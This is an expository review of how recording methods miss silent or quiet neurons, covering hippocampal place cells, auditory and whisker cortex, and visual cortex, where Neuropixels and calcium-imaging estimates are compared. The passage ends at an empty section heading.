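Stronger stimulation can apparently create a place field as well as reveal one. Heredi, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells*, review experiments in which one large, prolonged depolarisation turned a silent cell into a place cell. Experimenters could create the new field at any location they chose, and it persisted because the synapses active around the time of the depolarisation had strengthened. Among the studies they cite for this effect is *Manipulating Hippocampal Place Cell Activity by Single-Cell Stimulation in Freely Moving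 Mice*, in which Diamantaki, Coletta and colleagues (2018) stimulated 42 hippocampal neurons, some of them silent, through a pipette.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that silent cells lack the wiring to be place cells. They are weaker evidence about what silent cells do when no experimenter intervenes. The surrounding network may limit how many cells can be active at once. *Local feedback inhibition tightly controls rapid formation of hippocampal place fields* reports that induction works reliably in single cells, but that its success depends strongly on how many neurons are activated together. A neuron that easily becomes a place cell when activated alone might therefore stay silent because its neighbours are active.

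### Unequal chances of having a place field

Silent cells may be a fixed class, or all cells may be equally likely to have place fields. A third possibility is that every cell can have place fields but some are much more likely to have them than others. Rich, Liaw and Lee examined this in 2014 by recording in large environments. According to Heredi and colleagues, the 2014 study and two later ones ruled out equal odds and found a highly skewed distribution, in which most cells have a consistently low propensity to form place fields.

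The distribution is called gamma-Poisson, and it has two parts. Suppose a cell averages λ place fields per unit length of track, and the fields fall at random. The chance that it has no field on a track of length L is then e^(−λL), which is the Poisson part. The gamma part describes how λ varies from cell to cell, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. Averaging over all the cells gives the share with no field:

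share without a field = (1 + θL)^(−k)

θ sets the scale, and a smaller k means more inequality between cells. The following table compares equal odds with a skewed case in which k is 0.5 and θ is 3. These illustrative values were chosen so that half the cells have no field on a track of length 1.

| Track length | Cells without a field, equal odds | Cells without a field, skewed odds |
|---|---|---|
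| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% |

Longer tracks recruit previously silent cells in both columns, but recruitment soon slows when the odds are skewed. On average, a tenth of the cells would then supply 44% of all the place fields. An experimenter who used only the shortest track could not tell the two cases apart, because half the cells are silent in both.

A skewed distribution also blurs the distinction between silent cells and place cells. No cell in the model is permanently silent, because any λ above zero produces a field if the track is long enough. But a cell that averages one field per 100 lengths of track has only about a 10% chance of having one on a track ten lengths long. For most practical purposes that cell is silent, though it differs from a place cell only in its low propensity.

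Heredi and colleagues found a similar pattern over time. They used two-photon calcium imaging to follow the same CA1 cells in 20 mice for six days. In each session, the mice ran about 50 laps along a familiar eight-metre virtual corridor. On average, 50% of the cells showed no detectable activity in a session. That share stayed stable from day to day, but 54% of the silent cells became active by the next session. If every silent cell had had the same chance of becoming active, only about 2% (0.46⁵) of the first day's silent cells would have been silent on all six days. The actual share was higher, as expected if some cells have a persistently low propensity to be active. Cells that were active on more days were also much more likely to be place cells.

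Some of the persistent silence could come from the method, however. A cell whose fluorescent indicator works badly would look silent every day, and so would one that fires only isolated spikes. Heredi and colleagues found that cells active on all six days had more frequent calcium signals than cells active on fewer days, but not larger ones, which suggests that signal quality does not explain the differences between active cells. They could not check this for cells that were never active, because those cells produced no signals to measure.

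The turnover seen with the microscope also changes how an older electrode result can be interpreted. Best and Thompson recorded the same cells over many days and found their place fields remarkably stable, in one case for 153 days. Whenever a cell fired in the next session, its field was in the same location. Sometimes, though, an electrode recorded nothing in the next session, and the researchers advanced it until they found a new cell. An electrode cannot distinguish a place cell that has fallen silent from one it has lost, so a sample of cells that keep firing will exclude one of the main ways the hippocampal code changes.

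### Physical differences between silent cells and place cells

If cells differ in propensity, they presumably also differ physically. Heredi and colleagues looked for a physical difference by relocating some of the cells they had imaged. They recorded from 17 of them in brain slices and found that a cell's activity in the mouse did not correlate with its resting voltage, its electrical resistance, or the voltage needed to trigger a spike. In 23 cells, activity also did not correlate with the density of inhibitory synapses around the cell body. Only one of those 23 seems to have been silent, so that result is weak evidence about silent cells in particular.

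They did find a difference in spines, the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. Across 22 cells, spine density was about the same in silent cells and place cells, but place cells had larger spine heads (p = 0.022), which generally means stronger synapses. Active cells without a place field did not differ significantly from either group, and average spine size did not correlate with a cell's overall activity.

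Heredi and colleagues interpret the larger spines as a trace of synaptic plasticity. This would mean that a place cell has stronger synapses because of what happened to it in the corridor, so the larger spines need not be evidence of a lasting difference between types of cell. They measured the spines after the cells had become silent or active, so they cannot tell whether the larger spines helped to create the place fields or developed afterwards.

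An earlier experiment does point to a difference between future place cells and future silent cells. According to Heredi and colleagues, Epsztein, Brecht and Lee recorded from inside hippocampal cells and found that future place cells had a lower firing threshold and were more inclined to fire in bursts. The two results may not conflict as much as they appear to. The earlier team studied living animals in a new environment, whereas Heredi and colleagues studied a familiar environment and measured electrical properties in slices, where a cell loses most of its normal input. Seventeen cells may also be too few to detect a modest difference.

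The shape of a cell's dendrites probably changes more slowly than its synapses, so it is a better candidate for a lasting difference between silent and active cells. In *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration*, a statistical classifier used only dendrite shape to distinguish seven silent granule cells from six active ones, and it classified 11 of the 13 correctly. Active cells tended to have longer outer branches, while silent cells had more branches leaving the cell body. The researchers call the relationship subtle because it depends on several measurements combined, and 13 cells is a small sample for training and testing a classifier. If the relationship holds up, some dentate cells may be quiet in most environments because of how they grew, even though electrical current can make them fire.

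### How silent cells change the share of place cells

A hippocampal cell that is silent in one experiment is therefore best described as silent in that environment during that session. Some such cells would probably fire in another room or on another day. Others may be so unlikely to fire that they would stay silent in every environment a laboratory could provide. No experiment of ordinary length can distinguish the two groups with certainty.

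Leaving silent cells out of the total makes place cells look far more common. Thompson and Best (1990), in *Long-term stability of the place-field activity of single units*, state that over 90% of "spontaneously active" pyramidal cells in moving rats signal the animal's position. That wording is accurate, but a reader who overlooks "spontaneously active" could conclude that nearly the whole hippocampus is mapping the rat's surroundings at any one time.

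| Sample | Place cells among active cells | Place cells among all cells |
|---|---|---|
| Rats on a radial maze (Best and Thompson) | Nearly all | About 20% |
| CA1 in rodents, typical ranges (Heredi and colleagues) | 40–80% | 20–40% |
| Rat dentate gyrus (*Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells*) | 41–69% | 6–10% |

The middle row is based on typical proportions of CA1 pyramidal cells in a single environment: 20 to 40% are place cells, 10 to 30% fire without clear spatial tuning, and around half are silent. The bottom row gives a range because only 16 of the 27 active dentate cells provided enough data to analyse. Of those 16, 11 were spatially selective. The lower figures apply if none of the 11 unanalysed active cells were selective, and the higher figures apply if they were selective at the same rate as the 16 analysed cells.

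The share of cells counted as active also depends on how many environments are tested. In Best and Thompson's sample, about 20% of cells were active on the maze, but 37% were active in at least one of the three environments. The 37% figure is the better guide to how many cells can take part in mapping space, and the 20% figure is the better guide to how many represent a given environment. The figure of over 90% describes how active cells behave, so it cannot replace either.

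Leaving out silent cells also distorts estimates of sparseness. If the sample included only the 55 cells active on the maze, the measure *a* would be about five times too high. Best and Thompson found the cells under anaesthesia first, so their sample also included the silent cells, which count as zeros in the calculation.

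## Auditory and whisker cortex recorded without searching for active cells

Best and Thompson found quiet hippocampal cells by giving rats a drug that made the cells fire. Dykes and Lamour used a similar method in the area of the cortex that handles touch, as Ranjbar-Slamloo (2017) describes in *Sensory coding in supragranular cells of the vibrissal cortex*. They released glutamate, which excites neurons, as they advanced their electrodes. Only a quarter of the neurons they found responded to touch. The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down, and silent cells were much more common in layers 2, 3 and 6 than in layers 4 and 5. Cell-attached recording needs no drug, and two research groups have used it in awake rodents to estimate what an unselected sample of neurons does.

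### A population response built one cell at a time

Hromádka and colleagues recorded 166 neurons in the auditory cortex of 25 awake, head-fixed rats. They wanted to know how a whole population responds to a given sound, so they played the same sounds to many neurons instead of looking for each neuron's best sound. The main set was tones lasting a tenth of a second, mostly between 1 and 40 kHz. For some neurons, they also played sweeps through that range, bursts of white noise, or recordings of a jaguar, a bowhead whale, a frog and a bird.

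The researchers divided each response into 50-millisecond windows and grouped the tones into one-octave bands. For each neuron, band and window, they calculated the average firing rate and subtracted the neuron's spontaneous rate. They then pooled the values from all neurons as if they had recorded the neurons simultaneously. For tones of 50 or 60 decibels, 145 neurons had enough repetitions and supplied 2,079 values.

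A response counted as "well driven" if it exceeded the spontaneous rate by more than 20 spikes per second, which is one extra spike per window. Fewer than 5% of responses were well driven, whatever kind of sound the rats heard. About 10% of neurons showed any statistically significant increase in a given window.

The average firing rate nevertheless rose from 4.9 spikes per second before a tone to 7.0 in its first 50 milliseconds. At those rates, 100 neurons would fire about 25 spikes in a 50-millisecond window before the tone and 35 in the same length of time after it began. A few cells supplied most of the extra spikes, which explains how a method that measures summed activity can detect a clear response while most neurons barely change.

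The population response was sparse because half the neurons in the sample did not respond to tones at all, many responses were confined to a single window, and only about a quarter of the significant responses were large enough to count as well driven. Narrow tuning was not the cause, since the neurons that did respond usually did so over a broad range of frequencies.

The 5% figure has two limitations. It comes from averages, so a neuron that fires an extra spike on every second presentation falls below the threshold, and more than 5% of neurons may fire an extra spike on any one presentation. The researchers also required each cell to fire at least once, to rule out glial cells, which excluded neurons that stayed completely silent. Including these neurons would probably make little difference. If they made up 13% of the population, the figure would fall from 5% to 4.3%.

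### The shape of the firing-rate distribution

The spontaneous firing rates followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms formed a bell curve and the rates themselves had a long tail of high values. The 23 neurons that fired more than 9.5 spikes per second made up 16% of the sample and produced half of all the spikes. In a lognormal distribution with the sample's median and mean (2.8 and 4.9 spikes per second), about 15% of neurons would produce half the spikes, so the distribution describes the fastest-firing cells well.

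Earlier studies had usually reported an exponential distribution of firing rates. If rates were exponentially distributed with the same mean, 19% of neurons would produce half the spikes, so the busiest cells do little to distinguish an exponential distribution from a lognormal one. The two differ more for quiet cells, with 2% of neurons below 0.1 spikes per second in the exponential distribution and fewer than 0.1% in the lognormal. Hromádka and colleagues argued that the shortage of nearly silent cells in their data was real, because their method does not under-sample such cells.

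Their data cannot fully support that argument. Zero has no logarithm, so they removed rates of zero before fitting the curve. The 2,079 values cover three windows, or 693 values per window, but only 567 spontaneous rates were above zero, so they left out about 18% of the spontaneous rates. The remaining values are too coarse to describe very quiet cells, because twenty presentations provide only one second of spontaneous activity in total, and a single spike counts as a rate of one spike per second. The lognormal curve is a good description of neurons that fire fairly often, but it does not establish how many hardly fire.

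### Firing rates by layer in whisker cortex

O'Connor, Peron and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Activity in Barrel Cortex Underlying Vibrissa-Based Object Localization in Mice*, recorded neurons in barrel cortex while mice used that area to make a decision. On each trial, a pole came within reach of the whiskers in one of two positions about four millimetres apart. The mouse had to lick a spout for one position and not lick for the other. The researchers trimmed all but one row of whiskers and sampled every neuron their pipette encountered, across all the main cortical layers.

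| Layer | Neurons | Silent | Median rate (Hz) | Mean rate (Hz) | Share distinguishing the pole positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 41 | 11 (27%) | 0.18 | 3.04 | 17% |
| 4 | 27 | 0 | 3.48 | 11.96 | 63% |
| 5 | 24 | 1 (4%) | 9.13 | 11.87 | 79% |
| 6 | 14 | 2 (14%) | 0.48 | 2.30 | 21% |
| All | 106 | 14 (13%) | 1.54 | 7.35 | 43% |

Spikes were even more concentrated in whisker cortex than in auditory cortex. The busiest 10% of neurons fired about half of the spikes, and the quietest half fired less than 3%. Leaving out silent cells also raises the median firing rate, especially near the surface. In layer 2/3, the median rises from 0.18 to 0.62 spikes per second.

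The exact cut-off for a silent neuron was 0.0083 spikes per second (rounded to 0.01 earlier), or one spike every two minutes. A lognormal curve with the same median and mean as this whisker cortex sample greatly underestimates the number of silent neurons. It would put fewer than one neuron in 500 below the cut-off, whereas the researchers found about one in eight.

The last column of the table counts the neurons whose spikes before the mouse's average reaction time let an ideal observer tell the two pole positions apart. Using the best neuron, the observer was right 99.6% of the time, more often than the mouse. The observer could distinguish the positions from any neuron that fired more than 10 spikes per second, but from none that fired fewer than 0.49. An electrode that missed quiet cells would therefore overstate the share of informative neurons. Leaving out the 14 silent cells raises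 that share from 43% to 50%, and leaving out every cell that fired less than once a second could raise it to as much as 78%.

The 43% figure could also be too low, because the researchers counted the 14 silent cells as unable to distinguish the positions without collecting any task trials from them. If all 14 could distinguish the positions, the overall share would be 57%, and the share in layer 2/3 would be 44% instead of 17%. These are extreme cases, since many of the silent cells might have stayed silent during the task.

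Many neurons can carry useful information even when firing is unequal. O'Connor and colleagues used a count of about 6,500 neurons for a barrel column, the block of cortex devoted to one whisker. Although 8% of neurons supplied half of the difference in spike counts between the two pole positions, 43%, or about 2,800 per column, carried some information about the position. The researchers concluded that the code for the pole's position was highly redundant.

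### How far the pattern holds across areas and layers

Barth and Poulet (2012), in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, reviewed recordings from primary sensory cortex. They found that a minority of neurons produces most of the spikes, and that neurons in layer 4 and below fire more than those in the layers above. Some cells in the upper layers are silent, although the voltage changes that inputs cause in upper-layer cells are not sparse.

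Recordings from whisker cortex show that spikes can be rare even when input is common. Ranjbar-Slamloo cites work by Moore and Nelson in rats, in which 20 of 24 neurons showed a voltage response to whisker movement but only seven fired. Touch signals reach the cortex through the thalamus. In experiments by Brecht and colleagues, a whisker deflection evoked an average of 0.74 spikes per neuron in the thalamus, 0.14 in layer 4 of the cortex and 0.03 in layer 2/3. A later study found more spikes per neuron in the cortex, 0.41 in layer 4 and 0.11 in layer 2/3, with a similar proportional drop between the layers.

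In *Laminar structure of spontaneous and sensory-evoked population activity in auditory cortex*, Sakata and Harris (2009) recorded many neurons at once in rats and also identified individual pyramidal cells by their shape. The review *How do neurons work together?* reports that, in recordings of this kind, both spontaneous and sound-evoked activity are sparse among the pyramidal cells of layer 2/3 but dense among the larger pyramidal cells of layer 5 and among probable inhibitory neurons.

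Hromádka and colleagues found a weaker layer effect in the same area of the rat brain. Neurons in layer 2 fired significantly less than those in the other layers, which did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers estimated depth from the pipette's position and could not identify cell types with certainty, so mixing cell types within a layer may have hidden some of the difference between layers. The seven most responsive neurons all had narrow spikes, which suggests that several were inhibitory.

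The ranking of layers in whisker cortex may also depend on cell type. According to *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance*, excitatory neurons in layer 5 fire about as many spikes on average as neurons in layer 2/3, and those in layer 4 fire fewer. This conflicts with the table above. Fast-firing inhibitory cells are most abundant in layer 4, and O'Connor and colleagues could not separate them clearly by spike shape, so these cells may account for part of that layer's high mean.

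Neurons' firing rates also depend on the animal's state. In *Laminar-dependent effects of cortical state on auditory cortical spontaneous activity*, Sakata and Harris used juxtacellular recording and found that pyramidal cells near the surface fired less when the cortex was desynchronised, meaning that the activity of its neurons no longer rose and fell together. Recordings from a synchronised cortex, which is common under anaesthesia, may therefore make the upper layers look more active than they are in an alert animal.

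### Cells that are easy to patch

Cell-attached recording may favor cells that are easier to patch, and larger cells may be easier to patch. O'Connor and colleagues note that a large cell has more surface for a pipette to touch, so their sample probably contains too many large cells. If large cells also tend to fire more, as those in layer 5 of auditory cortex do, the full population fires less on average than the recorded sample.

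The pipette might also change how a cell fires. Hromádka and colleagues excluded recordings in which the firing rate gradually rose, since this could be a sign of damage. They also checked that quiet cells could still fire quickly, and most neurons produced two spikes less than 10 milliseconds apart at least once. The method needs only a loose seal between pipette and cell, so they could record almost every neuron the pipette touched. This should limit selection among the cells touched, though a pipette may still touch large cells more often.

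Imaging can check the pipette recordings without touching cells. O'Connor and colleagues imaged 551 neurons in layer 2/3 of four other mice and again found that most showed very little activity while a few were highly active. But their indicator responded only to bursts of more than three spikes, so it could not confirm how many cells were silent. *Spatial Organization of Neuronal Population Responses in Layer 2/3* (Kerr, de Kock and colleagues, 2007) reports a spontaneous rate of 0.25 spikes per second in rats, measured with imaging that could detect single spikes. This is close to the median from the mouse pipette recordings but far below their mean of 3.04. The pipette recordings may have oversampled active cells, or the difference may come from the species and what the animals were doing.

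The glutamate experiments, which did not select cells by how easily they could be patched, also found many quiet cells. But Ranjbar-Slamloo mentions at least one study in awake rats that applied drugs in a similar way and found a high proportion of spontaneously active neurons.

This bias affects the estimated share of silent cells much more than the estimate of how concentrated the spikes are. Suppose silent cells in whisker cortex were only half as likely as other cells to enter the sample. The 14 silent cells would then represent 28, and the silent share would rise from 13% to 23%. But the neurons that fired half the spikes would make up about 9% of the population instead of 10%.

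### Stimuli that may not suit the cells

In *High-velocity stimulation evokes “dense” population response in layer 2/3 vibrissal cortex*, Ranjbar-Slamloo and Arabzadeh (2016) tested in anaesthetised mice whether neurons that did not respond to the usual whisker movements would respond to a faster one. Researchers had typically moved whiskers at up to 1.2 degrees per millisecond. Ranjbar-Slamloo and Arabzadeh used that range and added a "sharp" movement of 3.8 degrees per millisecond, which imitated the tiny, fast slips that occur when a whisker brushes over an object.

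At standard speeds, every cell recorded from inside showed voltage changes that depended on speed, but only a small fraction fired in response. The sharp movement made a large fraction of the excitatory-type cells fire reliably, with either one precisely timed spike or none, and lowered the voltage at which they fired. Two-photon imaging confirmed that most neurons unresponsive to standard movements responded to the sharp one. The sparse response in layer 2/3 was therefore partly due to the experimenters' choice of stimuli.

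The dense response was much weaker in awake mice. Ranjbar-Slamloo recorded 155 neurons in five awake animals, and 16 to 29% of excitatory-type cells in the upper layers responded to mechanical stimulation, which again included the sharp movement. Yet 84% responded when he touched or moved the whiskers by hand. One neuron responded only when the mouse actively touched an object, and another only to taps on a particular whisker.

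These percentages are compatible because they measure different things. If ten kinds of touch each drove an independent random 17% of neurons, about 84% would respond to at least one, even though the response to each touch was sparse. The reported 84% may be somewhat high, because touching whiskers by hand is less repeatable than using a machine, and testing many kinds of touch makes it more likely that a neuron will appear to respond by chance.

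*Synthesis of a comprehensive population code for contextual features* provides further evidence that different neurons prefer different touches. The researchers moved five whiskers of awake mice in all 31 possible combinations while imaging the upper layers of whisker cortex. Roughly equal numbers of responsive neurons preferred each combination. Moving one whisker at a time would test only five of the 31 combinations and miss the preferred stimulus of most of these neurons.

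A loud burst of white noise, which contains many frequencies and starts abruptly, is probably the closest auditory equivalent to the sharp whisker movement. Hromádka and colleagues analysed the responses of 23 neurons to such bursts and still found fewer than 5% of response values in the well-driven range. But they deliberately chose natural sounds with no special importance to rats, so their experiment doesn't show how many neurons would respond to a meaningful sound.

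### Which estimates survive

In these two studies, between 10 and 16% of neurons produced about half of the spikes. This unequal distribution appears in spontaneous activity, so it does not depend on the choice of stimulus, and a moderate bias against silent cells barely changes it.

The pipette recordings still support the claim that layer 2/3 is quieter than deeper layers. *Neural coding in barrel cortex during whisker-guided locomotion* also supports it, since its silicon probes recorded higher baseline and peak firing rates in deeper layers. Probes tend to miss cells that fire slowly, which should make the upper layers look more active and reduce the contrast. The exact difference between layers remains uncertain because different samples contain different types of cell.

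The finding that under 5% of neurons are strongly active at any moment is also secure for the sounds Hromádka and colleagues used, at least in awake rats listening passively. The higher figures for awake whisker cortex do not contradict it, because they count every cell with a significant response, however small.

The share of unresponsive cells is much less certain. The whisker results suggest that many of the unresponsive auditory neurons would respond to other sounds. In whisker cortex, the researchers defined silent cells by their spontaneous firing, so the silent share of 13% does not depend on a stimulus. That figure is probably too low if pipettes favour large, active cells, and it does not measure how many of the silent neurons would have fired during the task.

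## Visual cortex measured by electrodes and by imaging

A cell-attached study covers about a hundred neurons. In the visual cortex, researchers can compare silicon probes with calcium imaging, each of which covers thousands. The two methods yield different estimates of how many neurons respond to a stimulus and how selective those neurons are. Before such large datasets existed, neuroscientists could only estimate how much of the visual cortex their electrodes had missed.

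### The estimate that 15% of V1 is understood

Bruno Olshausen and David Field made the best-known estimate for the primary visual cortex, or V1, in a 2004 book chapter and in the paper *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005). In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk based on the chapter, Olshausen argued that experimenters had favoured neurons that have large spikes, respond to visual stimuli or fire fast. He estimated that they had missed 5 to 10% of neurons because of small spikes, 5 to 10% because the neurons did not respond to visual stimuli, and 50 to 60% because of low firing rates. Allowing for overlap, he concluded that they had adequately sampled 40% of neurons, a figure he called generous.

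The estimate also depends on how well the standard model of V1 predicts the sampled neurons. In that model, a neuron sums the light and dark in its receptive field (the part of the visual field that affects it), and a few simple nonlinear steps turn the sum into a firing rate. In *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, Olshausen estimates that about 40% of cells have been studied and that 30 to 40% of the variance in their responses has been explained. Multiplying these figures gives 12 to 16%, which leaves about 85% of V1's function not understood.

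The 40% depends mostly on the number of slow cells. Olshausen illustrated the bias with an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which the share of cells below a cut-off t is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average rate. To miss 50 to 60% of cells, an experimenter would have to overlook every cell below 0.7 to 0.9 spikes per second if the average is 1, or below 2.8 to 3.7 if the average is 4. Spike sorting alone would not set the cut-off that high, because a cell that fires once a second produces 3,600 spikes in an hour and sorting requires only tens. Such a cut-off is more plausible if the experimenter listens only briefly at each depth.

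Siegle and colleagues found an average of 116 excitatory-type units per Neuropixels probe in mouse visual cortex. If the probe detects neurons up to 50 micrometres away, this implies that it recorded 42,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, or 47% of the roughly 90,000 excitatory neurons known to be there. The agreement with Olshausen's 40% may be a coincidence, because the 116 units include some that the researchers later rejected for poor quality, and the result depends heavily on the assumed distance. If the distance were 34 micrometres, close to the 31 that Letner and colleagues estimated for carbon fibres, no neurons would be missing.

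Olshausen's figure of 5 to 10% for unresponsive cells looks too low. The Allen Institute imaged about 60,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, and Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought* reports that fewer than 10% behaved as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the rest responded reliably but in more specialised ways, and the other third, about 30% of the whole sample, did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment. *More than expected* gives 23% for the same survey. Both figures are well above Olshausen's, but the survey used mice, and imaging can miss responses made up of isolated spikes.

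The share of variance explained is harder to interpret. The review *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), which Olshausen co-wrote, holds that we understand the visual system once we can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. But a neuron's response also varies when the stimulus stays the same. Olshausen cites an experiment in which ongoing activity in the surrounding population accounted for 80% of the variance in a V1 neuron's response. A model that uses only the image cannot predict this variance, even if it perfectly describes how V1 processes images. Whether the unexplained variance counts as missing knowledge of V1 depends on whether V1's function includes this ongoing activity.

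Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that the standard model explains nothing about the unsampled 60% of neurons. If it worked as well for them as for the sampled ones, the total would be about 35% instead of 14%. The Allen survey suggests that it works less well for them, so the true figure is probably between the two. The calculation also gives every neuron equal weight. In an exponential distribution, the slowest-firing 50 to 60% of neurons produce only 15 to 23% of the spikes, and Barth and Poulet found a similar concentration of spikes across the cortex. The sampled neurons would then account for about 80% of the spikes in V1.

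The 15% figure is therefore best treated as an argument about priorities, not a measurement. Olshausen's other criticisms do not depend on it. He pointed out that an image patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, far too many to test. He also complained that pressure to tell a story encourages researchers to show where a theory explains the data and not where it fails.

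### Search stimuli and cells without a receptive field

*More than expected*, which cites the concern about search stimuli, surveyed the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) of three macaques without positioning the electrodes to get the best signal from each cell. The researchers showed the monkeys flickering coloured noise and averaged the frames just before each spike. If a neuron fires when one small area turns bright, that area stands out in the average and marks the neuron's receptive field. Of 303 units, 75 (25%) had no measurable receptive field.

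About two-thirds of those 75 units fired more once the noise appeared, compared with 82% of the units that had a receptive field. The 75 also fired more slowly, at 7.3 spikes per second compared with 20.6, so a typical session of about 100 seconds yielded roughly 700 spikes rather than 2,000. An average based on fewer spikes is noisier. When the noise had larger pixels and higher contrast, only 9% of units lacked a receptive field, compared with 30% for the finer noise. Many of these neurons therefore seem to be visual cells that the finer stimulus drove too weakly.

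The true share of units without a receptive field could also be higher than 25%, because the researchers included such a unit only if another unit on the same channel had a receptive field. They did this to be sure they were recording in the LGN. Even so, some of the units may not have been LGN cells. Of the 303 units, 91 had spikes with an unusual upward shape, which the researchers attribute mainly to passing nerve fibres, probably from the retina.

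On single-channel electrodes, 21 of 48 units (44%) had no receptive field, a larger share than on the other electrodes. Searching with single electrodes should have the opposite effect if it favours responsive neurons. The researchers suggest that the single-channel electrodes' sharper tips and higher impedance explain the result. They did not compare recordings made with and without a search stimulus, so the size of the search bias remains unknown. The difference between coarse and fine noise shows that the choice of stimulus matters even without a search.

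### Mouse visual cortex with the same stimuli

Siegle and colleagues compared Neuropixels recordings with two-photon imaging in awake mice at the Allen Institute. In both experiments, the mice could run on a disc while they watched the same gratings, photographs and film clips. After restricting both datasets to probable excitatory neurons in five visual areas, the researchers had 11,030 units from 52 mice recorded with probes and 41,578 neurons from 170 mice recorded with imaging. They recorded different neurons with each method, so they compared distributions across cells.

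For the probes, a neuron's response on each presentation was its number of spikes. For imaging, it was the total size of the calcium events, which are sudden rises in fluorescence that a program extracts from the recording. A neuron counted as responsive if more than 25% of its responses to its best stimulus exceeded the 95th percentile of its activity during grey-screen periods. For drifting gratings, the best stimulus was one of 40 combinations of direction and speed, each shown 15 times. The test is lenient because a neuron that fired at random could pass up to about 20% of the time, since its average response to one of the 40 combinations will be high by chance.

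The researchers measured selectivity as lifetime sparseness, S, which they calculated only for responsive neurons. They compared the distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The probe recordings had a higher share of responsive neurons than the imaging data for every stimulus and in every area, while the imaged neurons were more selective. The neurons' preferences, such as for a grating's direction or drift speed, were consistent across the two methods.

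The gap in responsiveness was large enough to change a conclusion about the visual cortex. The Allen survey had grouped imaged neurons by which of the four stimulus types (drifting gratings, static gratings, photographs and films) they responded to reliably. Only about 10% responded to all four, and the largest group responded to none, which suggested that many neurons do something other than what standard models describe. When Siegle and colleagues grouped the probe units in the same way, about 40% responded to all four and the group that responded to none was empty. (They classified clusters of similar units by each cluster's average, so individual units in other groups may still have been unreliable.)

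Raising the threshold for probe units from 25% to 40% made their groups very similar to those from imaging. This suggests both methods detect the same pattern of preferences among stimulus types. But the researchers chose 40% because it gave the closest match, so the match cannot show which method is right about how many neurons respond.

They then tried several adjustments to find out where the differences came from.

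| Adjustment | Gap in responsiveness | Gap in selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the mix of cortical layers | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Matching how much the mice ran | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Simulating calcium signals from the spikes | Unchanged | Much smaller |
| Keeping only the most active imaged neurons | Much smaller | Larger |
| Removing contaminated probe units | Smaller | Smaller |

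Probe recordings in mice that carried the calcium indicator also ruled out that the indicator had made the imaged neurons less responsive. Responsiveness did not drop in these mice, and in some areas it rose slightly.

### Simulating calcium signals from spikes

Siegle and colleagues tested whether the indicator's behaviour could explain the gaps. They converted each unit's spikes into simulated fluorescence, including the indicator's amplification of bursts, and then extracted calcium events with the program they had used for the real imaging data.

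A calcium signal that grows faster than the spike count raises measured selectivity. Suppose a neuron fires eight spikes for one grating, four for each of two others and two for each of the remaining seven. Its lifetime sparseness is 0.30. If the calcium signal grows with the square of the spike count, the ten responses become 64, 16, 16 and seven 4s, and sparseness rises to 0.75, even though the neuron's firing and preferred grating are unchanged.

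Nearly all units became more selective in the simulation. The average Jensen–Shannon distance between the two methods' selectivity distributions for drifting gratings fell from 0.41 to 0.14. Random subsets of the imaging data differed from each other by 0.064 on average, so the simulation removed most but not all of the gap. The remaining gap was larger for static gratings, photographs and films.

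The share of responsive neurons barely changed. About 8% of units switched between responsive and unresponsive, in roughly equal numbers each way. Siegle and colleagues had expected a fall, because weak responses of isolated spikes often leave no calcium event. One likely reason for the small change is that the test of responsiveness depends on ranking. If a neuron's response to a grating is larger than 95% of its grey-screen activity, it will still be larger after both are squared. The indicator's distortion can therefore change selectivity greatly without changing the share of responsive neurons, so the gap in responsiveness must come mostly from something else.

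### Quiet cells and contaminated units

Siegle and colleagues removed the least active neurons from the imaging data to imitate the probes' bias towards active neurons. The response distributions best matched those from the probes when they kept the most active 39% of imaged neurons in V1, and between 7% and 34% in the other four areas. The remaining neurons were more selective than the ones removed, so the gap in selectivity between the two methods grew.

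Quiet cells missed by the probes are probably not the whole explanation. If they were, the share of neurons kept should be close to the share that the probes detect. The two are fairly close in V1, where the share kept was 39% and the density of recorded units implies that the probes detect about 47%. But one area needed a share of only 7%, which would mean that the probes miss 93% of excitatory neurons there. That is hard to reconcile with the 47% estimate, even though the estimate is rough.

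Contamination could account for the difference, because a few misassigned spikes can make an unresponsive neuron look responsive. Suppose a quiet neuron fires once every 50 seconds and doesn't respond to any grating. It fires no spikes in about 96% of two-second periods with a grey screen, so a single spike is enough to count as a response. Suppose also that a neighbour fires 20 spikes whenever its preferred grating appears, and the sorting program assigns 5% of them to the quiet neuron. The quiet neuron then gains an average of one spike per presentation of that grating, and at least one on 63% of presentations, well above the 25% needed to count as responsive.

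Real sorting errors may be worse than this, because they are more likely during bursts, and neurons often fire in bursts in response to their preferred stimuli. Contamination lowers selectivity, as merging does.

Siegle and colleagues detected contamination by looking for pairs of spikes too close together to come from one neuron, since a neuron needs a brief recovery period after each spike. They had already excluded the worst units. The simulated calcium signals they generated from the probe data matched the imaging data best, in both responsiveness and selectivity, when they kept only units with no such pairs.

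This filter also removes contaminated fast units more easily than contaminated slow ones, because the number of impossible pairs depends on the square of the firing rate. In a three-hour recording, if the recovery period is 1.5 milliseconds, a unit that fires once a second with 10% contamination should contain about three impossible pairs, while a unit with the same contamination that fires a tenth as often should contain only about 0.03. Some of the improvement could therefore come from having a larger share of slow units in the sample, which would make the probe data resemble imaging whether or not the slow units were clean.

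Even the cleanest units were less selective than the imaged neurons. Siegle and colleagues suggest either that some contamination remains undetected or that missed spikes at the end of bursts make the simulated signals too small. The relation between spikes and calcium may also change with the stimulus, which their simulation did not account for.

### Why imaging is not the true answer

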